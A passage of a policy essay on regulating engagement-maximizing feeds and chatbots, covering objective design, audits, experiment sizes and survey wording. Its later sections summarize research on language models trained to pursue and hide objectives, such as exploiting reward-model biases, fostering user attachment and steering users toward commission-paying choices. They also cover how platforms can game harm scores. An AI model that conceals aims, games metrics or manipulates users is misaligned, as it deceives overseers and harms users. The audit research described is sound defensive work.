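A law could instead list terms that every formula must include. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows why that can fail too. It considers objectives that reward every attribute people care about but may trade them off differently than people do. In some outcomes, no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possibilities are bounded, at least one of these objectives leads to the least valuable of those outcomes.

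In the recommender example, suppose a law requires the formula to include quality, diversity and well-being, and the company gives them weights of 100, 1 and 1. The outcome that scores highest under this formula has a quality of almost 10 but only 0.1 each of diversity and well-being. Users get 10.2 in total, barely more than the 10 they would get if the formula included only quality.

Cross and colleagues also examine approval tests. They imagine a system that controls two switches at a railway junction. It values three of the four possible settings exactly as its operators do, but it gives its highest value to the fourth, in which the trains collide. They prove that, in a world that varies continuously, no test that tolerates even a tiny rate of disagreement can rule out such an objective. The disagreement can be confined to a region too small for the test to detect, while a powerful enough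 optimizer will seek out that region.

The proof shows only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Its example is artificial, and most objectives that pass a strict test might still be good. The result is a reason to distrust certificates that a formula is safe no matter how hard a system pursues it, but only a weak reason to expect catastrophe from any particular feed.

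One response is to regulate how hard the system optimizes. Cross and colleagues mention quantilizers, which pick at random from among the best options. Suppose a feed has 1,000 candidate posts and mistakenly gives its top score to a harmful one. A system that always shows the top post will show it, while one that picks at random from the top 10% has a 1% chance of showing it. This protects users much less if most of the top 100 posts are harmful.

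### Forbidding a causal path

Some researchers would leave the named quantity alone and instead remove the system's incentive to change the user. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) note that it would be hard to specify which preferences a recommender should encourage, so they prefer to give it no incentive to influence preferences.

The method starts from a diagram with one box for what the system shows, one for the user's tastes and one for the clicks that earn the system a reward. An arrow runs from the first box straight to the clicks, because people click on things they see. Another runs from the first box to the user's tastes, and a third from the tastes to the clicks. The system can therefore earn clicks in two ways, by serving the tastes a user has or by giving the user tastes that are easier to serve.

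A system has a control incentive over tastes if it could change its reward by setting them separately from everything else its decision affects. The incentive is possible only if a diagram of the system has a chain of arrows from the decision, through tastes, to the reward. An engineer can check for such a chain without knowing the numbers behind the diagram. Finding one doesn't prove that a particular system has the incentive, since the effect could be zero.

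*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves, for its own definition of intention, that a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if there is a chain of this kind. Laws that name an aim could use this condition as a first filter, because checking it doesn't require the company to state its motives.

To remove the incentive, the designer trains the system on a path-specific objective, which is the reward the system would have earned if the user's tastes had developed as they would under some default action. Suppose a system shows a user 100 posts a week for two weeks, and can choose word puzzles or angry political clips. The user clicks on half of the puzzles each week. The user clicks on 40% of the clips in the first week, but acquires a taste for them and clicks on 90% in the second.

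Ordinary training favors the clips, with 40 + 90 = 130 clicks against 100 for the puzzles. If the system gets credit only for the clicks that the user's original tastes would have produced, the clips count for 40 + 40 = 80 and the puzzles become the better choice. The system can still respond to a change it didn't cause, so if a friend gets the user interested in politics, the clips become the better choice again.

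A legislator would have to specify which aspects of a user a system must not have an incentive to change. A language course has an incentive to change what its students know, which nobody wants to forbid. In their simulation of a recommender, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but let the system build loyalty, because they considered it fine to earn loyalty through good service. Greater loyalty made users more active. Under a law on compulsive use, the main dispute would be over the difference between loyalty and compulsion.

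The simulation also shows that removing an incentive may not remove the harm. Simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift in their preferences. Path-specific training slowed the drift with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it. The approach is safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to be harmful. That is doubtful for social media, since the habit formation that Allcott and colleagues found could occur whatever the system is trained to optimize.

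Path-specific effects are also hard to verify, because beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't measure them. To measure one for the clips, a researcher would need second-week clicks from someone who had received clips all along but still had the tastes of a person who hadn't. No such user exists, so the researcher has to rely on a simulation or on extra assumptions.

### Which version of the user to compare with

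In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) allow a system to influence preferences but penalize it for doing so. They train a model on past choices to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then compare how engaging the recommender's choices would be under those predicted preferences and under preferences considered safe, and treat a larger gap as greater cause for concern.

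They use two safe baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is "natural" preferences, meaning those the user would develop with a recommender that chose at random. The system then maximizes a sum:

engagement + ν₁ × (engagement judged by initial preferences) + ν₂ × (engagement judged by natural preferences)

The outcome depends on the weights ν₁ and ν₂ as much as on the terms. With only the initial baseline, the clips score 130 + 80ν₁ and the puzzles score 100 + 100ν₁, so the puzzles score higher only if ν₁ is above 1.5.

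Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, with all three terms weighted equally:

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Seeks long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Seeks long-term engagement, with the extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The extra terms reduced engagement by 30% and produced recommendations that fit users' earlier preferences far better. Some improvement was to be expected, since the researchers trained the system on the same measures they used to judge it. They had also built the simulation so that manipulating users increased engagement. More encouragingly, a system trained on a model of users, learned only from logged choices, did nearly as well. If real people are as predictable as the simulated users, a company could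 in principle try this on its own records before exposing anyone to a new feed.

Neither baseline is neutral. Suppose that a user with a random feed would have come across some political clips anyway and would click on 70% of them by the second week. The path-specific objective then gives different answers depending on the comparison:

| Tastes used for the second week | Clicks on clips | Clicks on puzzles | The system shows |
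|---|---|---|---|
| The tastes the clips produce | 40 + 90 = 130 | 100 | Clips |
| The user's initial tastes | 40 + 40 = 80 | 100 | Puzzles |
| Tastes after a random feed | 40 + 70 = 110 | 100 | Clips |

Using initial preferences as the standard makes every change suspect, including changes that come with growing up. It would have counted against the recommendations that led the journalist Ellie House to question her sexuality. If someone has used an app since the age of 12, their initial preferences may also be a product of that app. Natural preferences allow for change, but a random feed is an odd way to represent life without a recommender, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is an approximation.

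*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose values can change, so the same event can be good by the standards of an earlier self and bad by those of a later one. Standard training methods may then reward a system for influencing, in questionable ways, which standards a person ends up with. Kleinberg's model avoids the underlying difficulty by stipulating that the reflective self is right. But there is no obvious reason to side with either a person at 14 or the same person at 17, and a law that penalized changes in preferences would have to favor one of them.

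### When a system learns something other than its reward

So far, we have assumed that the system pursues the formula its designers wrote. Training doesn't guarantee this, because a system can score well for reasons the designers didn't anticipate.

The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a strong form of this worry, which is central to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On this view, current training methods produce AI systems with "a complex tangle of strange, inhuman drives/heuristics" that happened to earn reward and could be disastrous in much more powerful systems. A regulator of chatbots needs only a weaker version of this worry.

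Suppose a company rewards a chatbot only for replies that users endorse the next day. In training, the chatbot chooses between pairs of replies, and in 95% of pairs the endorsed reply also keeps the user talking longer. A chatbot that has learned to keep people talking will choose the endorsed reply 95% of the time, so training may barely distinguish it from one that has learned what the company wanted. If the endorsed reply is the one that keeps lonely users talking longer only half the time late at night, the first chatbot will choose wrongly with those users half the time, even though inspectors would find nothing wrong with the company's reward function.

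The reverse can also happen. A system rewarded for the minutes people spend using it might learn to give good cooking lessons, if those kept people engaged during training, and continue giving them even where something worse would keep people longer.

How often training produces such mismatches is an open question, and arguing that they are possible doesn't answer it. Cross and colleagues point to evidence that machine learning favors simple functions, which might make some unintended aims more likely than others. But they add that almost any function counts as simple under a suitable measure of simplicity, so a useful estimate would require knowing more about the training process.

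### Forbidding an effect instead

Several of these results do not apply to a ban on an effect, such as lost sleep. If two formulas produce the same behavior, users lose the same amount of sleep under both, so a company cannot evade the ban by adding a potential or by counting minutes away. Switching from minutes to visits does not help either if users still lose sleep. The ban also applies whether the system learned to pursue its reward or something else.

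The result on incomplete objectives still applies, because a law can protect only the effects it lists. In the recommender example, suppose the company may maximize revenue and quality but must keep well-being at 5 or above. Revenue and quality then reach 6.1 each, and diversity falls to zero because the law sets no minimum for it. Users get a total of 11.1, which is better than the 10 they got from the ban on revenue. A second minimum of 5, for diversity, would raise their total to 15.

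An effect is also easier to establish than an incentive. A randomized experiment can compare how much sleep people lose with two different feeds without having to separate the loss caused by changed tastes from the loss caused by interesting posts. But a test that ends too early can miss a difference that appears later, as with the two notification systems.

The law would still have to specify the baseline for comparison. Suppose teenagers sleep 7.0 hours a night with a company's current feed, 7.2 with last year's feed, 7.6 with a chronological one and 7.9 with no app at all. With the current feed, they lose 12, 36 or 54 minutes of sleep, depending on the baseline. If the law forbade a loss of more than 30 minutes, the feed would be legal compared with last year's feed, but illegal compared with a chronological feed or no app.

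## How an auditor can tell what a system optimizes for

An auditor can start to find out what a feed maximizes by reading its ranking code. X's published code shows which user actions the software tries to predict. If the auditor also had the weights, they could score two posts and see which ranks higher. The code and weights together are enough to establish whether a formula gives weight to viewing time, or whether it uses personal data at all.

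The auditor also has to confirm that the company runs the code it handed over. To do this, the auditor can run a sample of logged posts through the code and compare the resulting order with what users saw. A platform's own explanations are a poor substitute. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) cites a study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos those accounts received, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos".

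### Why a company launches a change

Code doesn't show why a company chose its weights, as with the sharing term in Instagram's formula. An auditor with a full set of launch records could infer the objective from the company's decisions, as in this invented example:

| Change | Effect on visits | Effect on users who call their time well spent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05% | +0.4 points | Launched |
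| 2 | +0.04% | −0.3 points | Launched |
| 3 | −0.03% | +0.5 points | Rejected |
| 4 | −0.02% | −0.2 points | Rejected |

Changes 1 and 4 are uninformative because both measures support the same decision. Changes 2 and 3 suggest that the company puts visits first, whatever its formula contains. The auditor needs the rejected changes as well as the launched ones. Without change 3, the company could say it would have accepted fewer visits for a large enough benefit.

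Outsiders mostly see such records through lawsuits. In the federal case over addictive design, the plaintiffs allege that the platforms are "designed to maximize screen time", according to the Northern District of California. Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication, reports that one filing quotes a warning to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta was "not on track" in its main work on well-being, which included problematic use. The warning shows that Meta had a goal for reducing problematic use and expected to miss it, but not how much engagement Meta would have given up to meet it. Meta denied cutting its well-being work and said it had increased the funding.

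Plaintiffs also choose which documents to quote. According to TechSpot, Meta says later filings take its documents out of context. A complete record of launch decisions would address that complaint better than more quotations would.

### What the first European audits checked

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Solarova and colleagues compared four reports from the first round, published in late 2024. Ernst & Young had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. The auditors answered the same legal questions in quite different ways:

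| Question | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users control their recommendations? | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Confirmed that the settings existed and were easy to reach | Couldn't get enough evidence for the whole period |
| Does the platform know who is a minor? | Reported "reasonable accuracy" but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion because of a Commission investigation |
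| Do advertisers target people by sensitive data? | Checked that advertisers can't select such data | Noted who was responsible under the contract | Tested whether the system blocks forbidden keywords |

A platform could pass Meta's test of user control with a switch that does nothing. TikTok's auditors gave negative conclusions where they admitted they couldn't verify something, while YouTube's gave positive ones on claims without supporting figures. Platforms already select and pay their auditors, and this difference gives auditors another reason to keep quiet about what they couldn't check.

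Solarova's team read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential versions may describe better tests. But the three rules the team examined are simpler than a ban on an engagement objective, and the auditors still disagreed about what to measure. The auditor in Meta's settlement with the states will at least have specific limits to check.

### Testing a feed from outside

Solarova and colleagues recommend adding tests with automated accounts that imitate users. To find out whether a platform profiles minors for advertising, they would create accounts aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25 with the same interests, run each for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and count the advertisements that match those interests. If the younger accounts didn't see significantly fewer matching advertisements than the older ones, the researchers would conclude that the platform profiles minors.

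That conclusion doesn't follow. With too few accounts, even a large difference can fail to reach significance, and a platform that obeyed the law would fail the test. A better test would compare 15-year-olds who like gaming with 15-year-olds who like fitness. If the platform isn't profiling them, both groups should see much the same advertisements.

An auditor could use a similar test to reveal part of a feed's objective without the company's help. Two sets of accounts would watch the same cooking videos to the end, and one set would also mark each video as uninteresting. If both sets keep receiving the same number of cooking videos, the feed is prioritizing viewing time over what users say they want, contrary to the European Commission's guidelines on minors.

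Automated accounts follow scripts that real users don't, and Solarova's team notes that other researchers often can't replicate the results, partly because platforms change so quickly. These accounts also can't show whether a feed causes compulsive use, because they don't lose sleep or regret the time they spend on it.

### How many people an experiment needs

Suppose that 3.0% of users have severe problems without a feature and 3.3% with it. For a holdout experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level, the number of people it needs in each group is:

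n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.030 and p₂ is 0.033. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Each group therefore needs 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0319) / 0.003², or about 53,000 people. Because the difference is squared, detecting a rise half as large, to 3.15%, would take about 208,000 people per group.

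The experiment needs 53,000 people in each group whose outcomes the researchers know. If severe problems show up only in a survey and 1% of users answer it, the company has to invite 5.3 million people in each group. A large platform can do this, but a service with 40,000 users can't run the experiment.

The law's burden of proof matters as much as the number of people in the test. Suppose a law forbids features that raise the rate of severe problems by 0.3 percentage points or more, and a regulator must show a statistically significant rise. A company could protect itself by running a small test. A test with 10,000 people in each group would detect a true rise from 3.0% to 3.3% only about 23% of the time.

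If the company instead has to show that any rise is smaller than 0.3 points, a small test makes it less likely to pass. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.47 points, so the company would fail even if it measured no effect. A company with a harmless feature would need about 51,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing. That is about as many as before, but the company now has a reason to run the experiment properly.

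Only the platform can assign its users to different versions, and it controls who sees the results. Plaintiffs accuse Meta of burying "causal" evidence of harm, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). An outside auditor can't rely on a company's experiments without a right to see all of them, including those it stopped early.

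### How the wording of a survey changes the figure

Companies have surveyed their users about problematic use for years. The best documented example is *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* by Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019), who all worked at Facebook. According to Egypt Independent, Facebook released the study several months after an internal proposal for an audit that the company never carried out.

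In May 2018 they surveyed 20,505 American users and matched the answers with four weeks of activity records. A user counted as having problematic use only by reporting both of the following:

- **Serious harm:** getting less sleep because of Facebook "very often" or "always", relationships hurt "very much", work or school performance hurt "greatly", or a "very negative" effect on life overall.
- **Poor control or preoccupation:** "very little or no control" over time spent, or being "very" or "extremely" concerned about missing posts.

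By this definition, 3.1% of American users had problematic use. Cheng and colleagues call the figure an upper bound because clinical definitions usually require problems in several areas of life. But it is low in one respect, because it counts only the most extreme answers and leaves out someone who "sometimes" loses sleep and has "a little control." The respondents' average age was 44.5, and younger people were more likely to report problems, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for teenagers.

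Requiring both parts has a large effect on the measured rate. If 8% of users reported serious harm, 10% reported poor control and 3% reported both, the rate would be 3% under Facebook's rule and 15% under a rule that accepted either. Facebook's researchers required both because staying up late may not be a problem for someone who feels in control of it. South Carolina's law does not require both.

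Later disclosures contained much higher numbers:

| Survey | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, United States, 2018 | Serious harm together with poor control or preoccupation | 3.1% |
| Facebook surveys that the press reported in 2021 | A broader definition of problematic use | About 360 million people, or one user in eight |
| Instagram, 2019 | At least one mental health issue in the past 30 days | At least one user in two |

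The second figure comes from a Wall Street Journal article that Slashdot quotes. The third comes from a survey of 22,000 people, which Mississippi's Attorney General Lynn Fitch (2024) describes in a summary of the state's lawsuit. This third figure is a poor measure of compulsive use because a person can have a mental health issue without using Instagram heavily, and even heavy use may not be the cause.

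Facebook's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021) argues that the company's broader survey overstated the problem. One question asked how often people found it difficult to manage their time on Facebook, which assumes that they sometimes do. The survey also couldn't show whether Facebook disrupted people's sleep or people who couldn't sleep turned to Facebook. These are fair points, but they also apply to the 3.1% figure from the earlier survey. That survey asked how often people got less sleep than they wanted "because you're using Facebook", which makes the same kind of assumption.

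A regulator can still use an imperfect questionnaire to compare two versions of a feed, because users of both versions answer the same questions. The wording matters much more if a law sets an absolute limit. If a law allowed problematic use among at most 5% of users, Facebook would pass under its narrow definition of problematic use but fail under its broad one.

In the activity records, people with problematic use spent more time on Facebook overall, but a smaller share of it in the News Feed and a larger share looking at profiles. They also messaged friends more. An auditor who examined only the feed could therefore miss much of what they did. People with problematic use were 2.6 times as likely as others to deactivate their accounts. Yet they rated Facebook as more valuable, so asking people whether they value a service won't reliably identify those it harms.

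### When a better score doesn't mean less harm

Once a regulator announces a measure, a company can try to improve the measurement without improving the product. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) works out when a safety score can withstand this. The paper considers measures like those that Ofcom, the British regulator, has proposed collecting when platforms test recommenders.

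In one audit model, software gives every post a harm score from 0 to 1, and a feed passes if the average score of the posts it recommends is below a limit. But a platform can present the same content with a different caption, thumbnail or paraphrase. If one version of a harmful post scores 0.95 and another 0.15, the platform can show the second and pass.

Their repair is to group versions that mean the same thing and give every version the highest score in its group. Burnat and Davidson prove that no smaller adjustment can treat equivalent versions alike without lowering some post's score. The repaired score then limits how much harmful content the feed can contain:

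H ≤ M/α + η

H is the true share of recommendations that are harmful, and M is the average repaired score. α is the lowest repaired score of any group that the auditor has labeled harmful. η is the largest share of recommendations for which the auditor's labels could be wrong. If the labels are correct, every harmful recommendation adds at least α to the total score, so H can't exceed M/α. For example, if α is 0.85 and the limit on M is 0.20, at most 23.5% of recommendations can be harmful.

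Burnat and Davidson tried this on an invented catalog of four harmless posts and three harmful ones, each harmful post having a high-scoring and a low-scoring version. They assumed that the platform would choose whichever mix earned it the most:

| Limit on the average score | Harmful share with original scores | Harmful share with repaired scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.2% |
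| 0.20 | 100% | 7.4% |

Across 500 random catalogs with a limit of 0.20, the harmful share averaged 100% with the original scores and 11.6% with the repaired ones. The platform's average payoff fell from 0.887 to 0.684, so a real company would have good reason to argue over the groups.

The guarantee fails if there is a kind of harmful post that the software doesn't recognize in any version. If the highest score in one harmful group is 0.05, the bound becomes 0.20/0.05, or 400%, which rules out nothing. The labels must also be right for every version, not just on average, because a platform could fill its feed with the one version that the auditor wrongly labeled harmless. Burnat and Davidson used only synthetic scores and payoffs, and they left out sampling error, bargaining over the rules, and new versions that the auditor hadn't foreseen.

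Their model treats harm as a property of a post, while compulsive use develops over many posts and days. But measures of use can be gamed in the same way. Cheng and colleagues counted a new session whenever someone returned after at least 60 seconds away. If a regulator limited the share of sessions longer than an hour, a platform could lock its users out for a minute after every 59, and four hours on the platform would count as four sessions, each under an hour.

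The equivalent repair would give all evenings with the same total minutes the score of an evening without breaks. The platform would then gain nothing from the lockouts, but it would also gain nothing from a pause that helped people leave and come back later for something they wanted. The regulator would therefore have to decide which breaks count as real.

### Searching a language model for a hidden aim

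A chatbot has no ranking formula for an auditor to read, and it may have learned to pursue something other than its reward. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find an aim that they hadn't been told about. The researchers first gave a model 52 false beliefs about what earns high scores from reward models, the systems that rate responses during training. One was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense, as *Diff Mining* (2026) recounts. They trained the model to act on these beliefs to get higher scores, and then to conceal that it was doing so.

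Three of four teams discovered the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model and had no access to its parameters or training data. When Anthropic later gave the same task to AI investigators, one working alone succeeded 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many succeeded 42%. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key.

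*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. In one behavior, which is close to the subject of companion laws, the model secretly aims to make users attached to it and steers conversations toward emotional connection. An AI investigator reliably identified this behavior just by chatting with the models, because it showed in their ordinary replies even though they had been trained not to admit to it.

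Most of the other behaviors were harder to find. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts overall. The best additional tool, which has the model continue many varied pieces of text outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%. Even these figures are generous, because the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Averaged across all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger one might do better.

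A chatbot that sought attachment only from lonely users would probably be among the harder ones to detect. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, and the investigator rarely noticed this by chatting. So passing an audit is weak evidence that a chatbot has no hidden aim. Suppose that 20% of companion chatbots have a hidden aim and that an audit finds it 58% of the time, without false alarms. Among the chatbots that pass, 9.5% would still have one (0.084/0.884). If the audit finds it only 22.2% of the time, 16% of those that pass would have one.

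Some audits may fail because the model barely shows the behavior they are looking for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before testing a new method that retrains a small part of a model. Only seven showed their documented behavior clearly enough to be used in the test. The method worked on all seven, but it still needs to be tested on behavior that nobody deliberately trained into a model.

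Other recent methods differ mainly in the access they require. *Diff Mining* compares the words a model favors before and after its final training, so an auditor needs both versions. In the model from the 2025 experiment, "chocolate" was among the words it picked out. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) examines a model's internal activity, which revealed a planted aim of promoting a fictional dessert brand. But the researchers ranked their findings by comparing conversations in which the aim appeared with ones in which it didn't, which is harder for an auditor who doesn't know the aim.

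One method of detecting a chatbot's hidden intentions needs only its replies and a separate, freely available model. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, gave a small model a secret goal, either to harm users or to become their closest friend, and told it to behave helpfully anyway. A filter removed any reply that looked suspicious. Amram then used a model without chat training to measure how probable each remaining reply was, given a description of each possible intention.

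With 30 replies from each source, the method ranked the two secret intentions correctly 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 64% for GPT-4.1 when asked directly which intention lay behind the replies. The auditor has to propose the right intention to test for, and Amram supplied the intentions through written instructions rather than training. An auditor might also detect an aim in replies that harm nobody, which raises a question for laws like China's ban on making dependence a "service objective".

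### Measuring whether a chatbot steers its users

An auditor can also measure how a model's messages affect people, without determining the model's goal. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) presents such a test for travel assistants, which may earn more commission from some hotels than from others. An ordinary sales test can't detect steering, because bookings rise whether the assistant finds better trips or talks people into worse ones.

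Liu instructed one language model to write sales messages that would maximize commission and had another play the traveler. Each simulated traveler considered the same trip twice, once with the sales message and once with a bare statement of the price, commission rate and extras. The traveler model rated the trip's fit and risk, its trust in the message and how urgent the offer seemed. A fixed formula then calculated a decision from those ratings, the price and the traveler's budget.

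In 143 such pairs, 12 travelers accepted only after the sales message and one accepted only after the factual one, a difference of 7.7 percentage points (11/143). With a different model playing the traveler, the difference was 3.5 points, which wasn't statistically significant, but in a larger follow-up it was 3.0 points, which was.

Liu presents the result as quotable in a compliance report, but it would need several qualifications. The 143 pairs came from travelers who were already close to accepting or refusing, so the effect among all travelers would be smaller. Both messages recommended the same trip, so the test can't detect steering in the choice of trip. Because the comparison message contained no persuasion, an assistant told to please the traveler might also have increased acceptance. To isolate the effect of commission, the auditor would have to compare that assistant with the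 one seeking commission.

Liu cites an experiment with real people that avoids the last problem. Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 participants choose e-books and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the rest. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time through a chatbot and 22.4% of the time through ordinary search, and most didn't notice the steering.

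The same design could test an engagement objective. A company could ask users how long they plan to chat, randomly assign them a chatbot trained with or without a reward for continued conversation, and compare how much longer than planned each group stayed. An outsider could run this test with an open model, but not with a commercial chatbot unless the developer supplied both versions.

### What an outsider can check today

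The access an auditor needs depends on what the law defines:

| What the law defines | What an outsider can establish | What a full check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Listed features and default settings | Whether test accounts have them | The rules for who gets which version |
| A feed that uses personal data | That it does, if test accounts see different posts | Code and input data, to show that it doesn't |
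| A limit on hours | Whether it stops a test account | Usage logs and age estimates |
| Weight on engagement in a ranking formula | Little, unless the company publishes its formula | Code, weights and proof that the company uses them |
| Engagement as a company's goal | Whatever emerges in lawsuits and leaks | Records of launched and rejected changes |
| A rise in compulsive use | How common it is, but not what caused it | Randomized experiments on the platform's users |
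| Specific manipulative replies | How often they occur in test conversations | Records of conversations with vulnerable users |
| A chatbot's hidden aim | Sometimes, if it shows in ordinary replies | Parameters, training data and earlier versions |

An outsider with test accounts can prove some violations of the rules on features, personal data, hours and specific replies. Proving compliance is harder, because a company could treat test accounts differently or use a prohibited practice only on the kinds of users the auditor didn't imitate.

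Access to records may not be enough to enforce a rule about compulsive use, because the company may never have run the right experiment. A regulator would need the power to order that experiment and to set its questions, length and number of participants before it starts. Otherwise the company could choose a three-week test with 10,000 people in each group and truthfully report that it found no significant harm.
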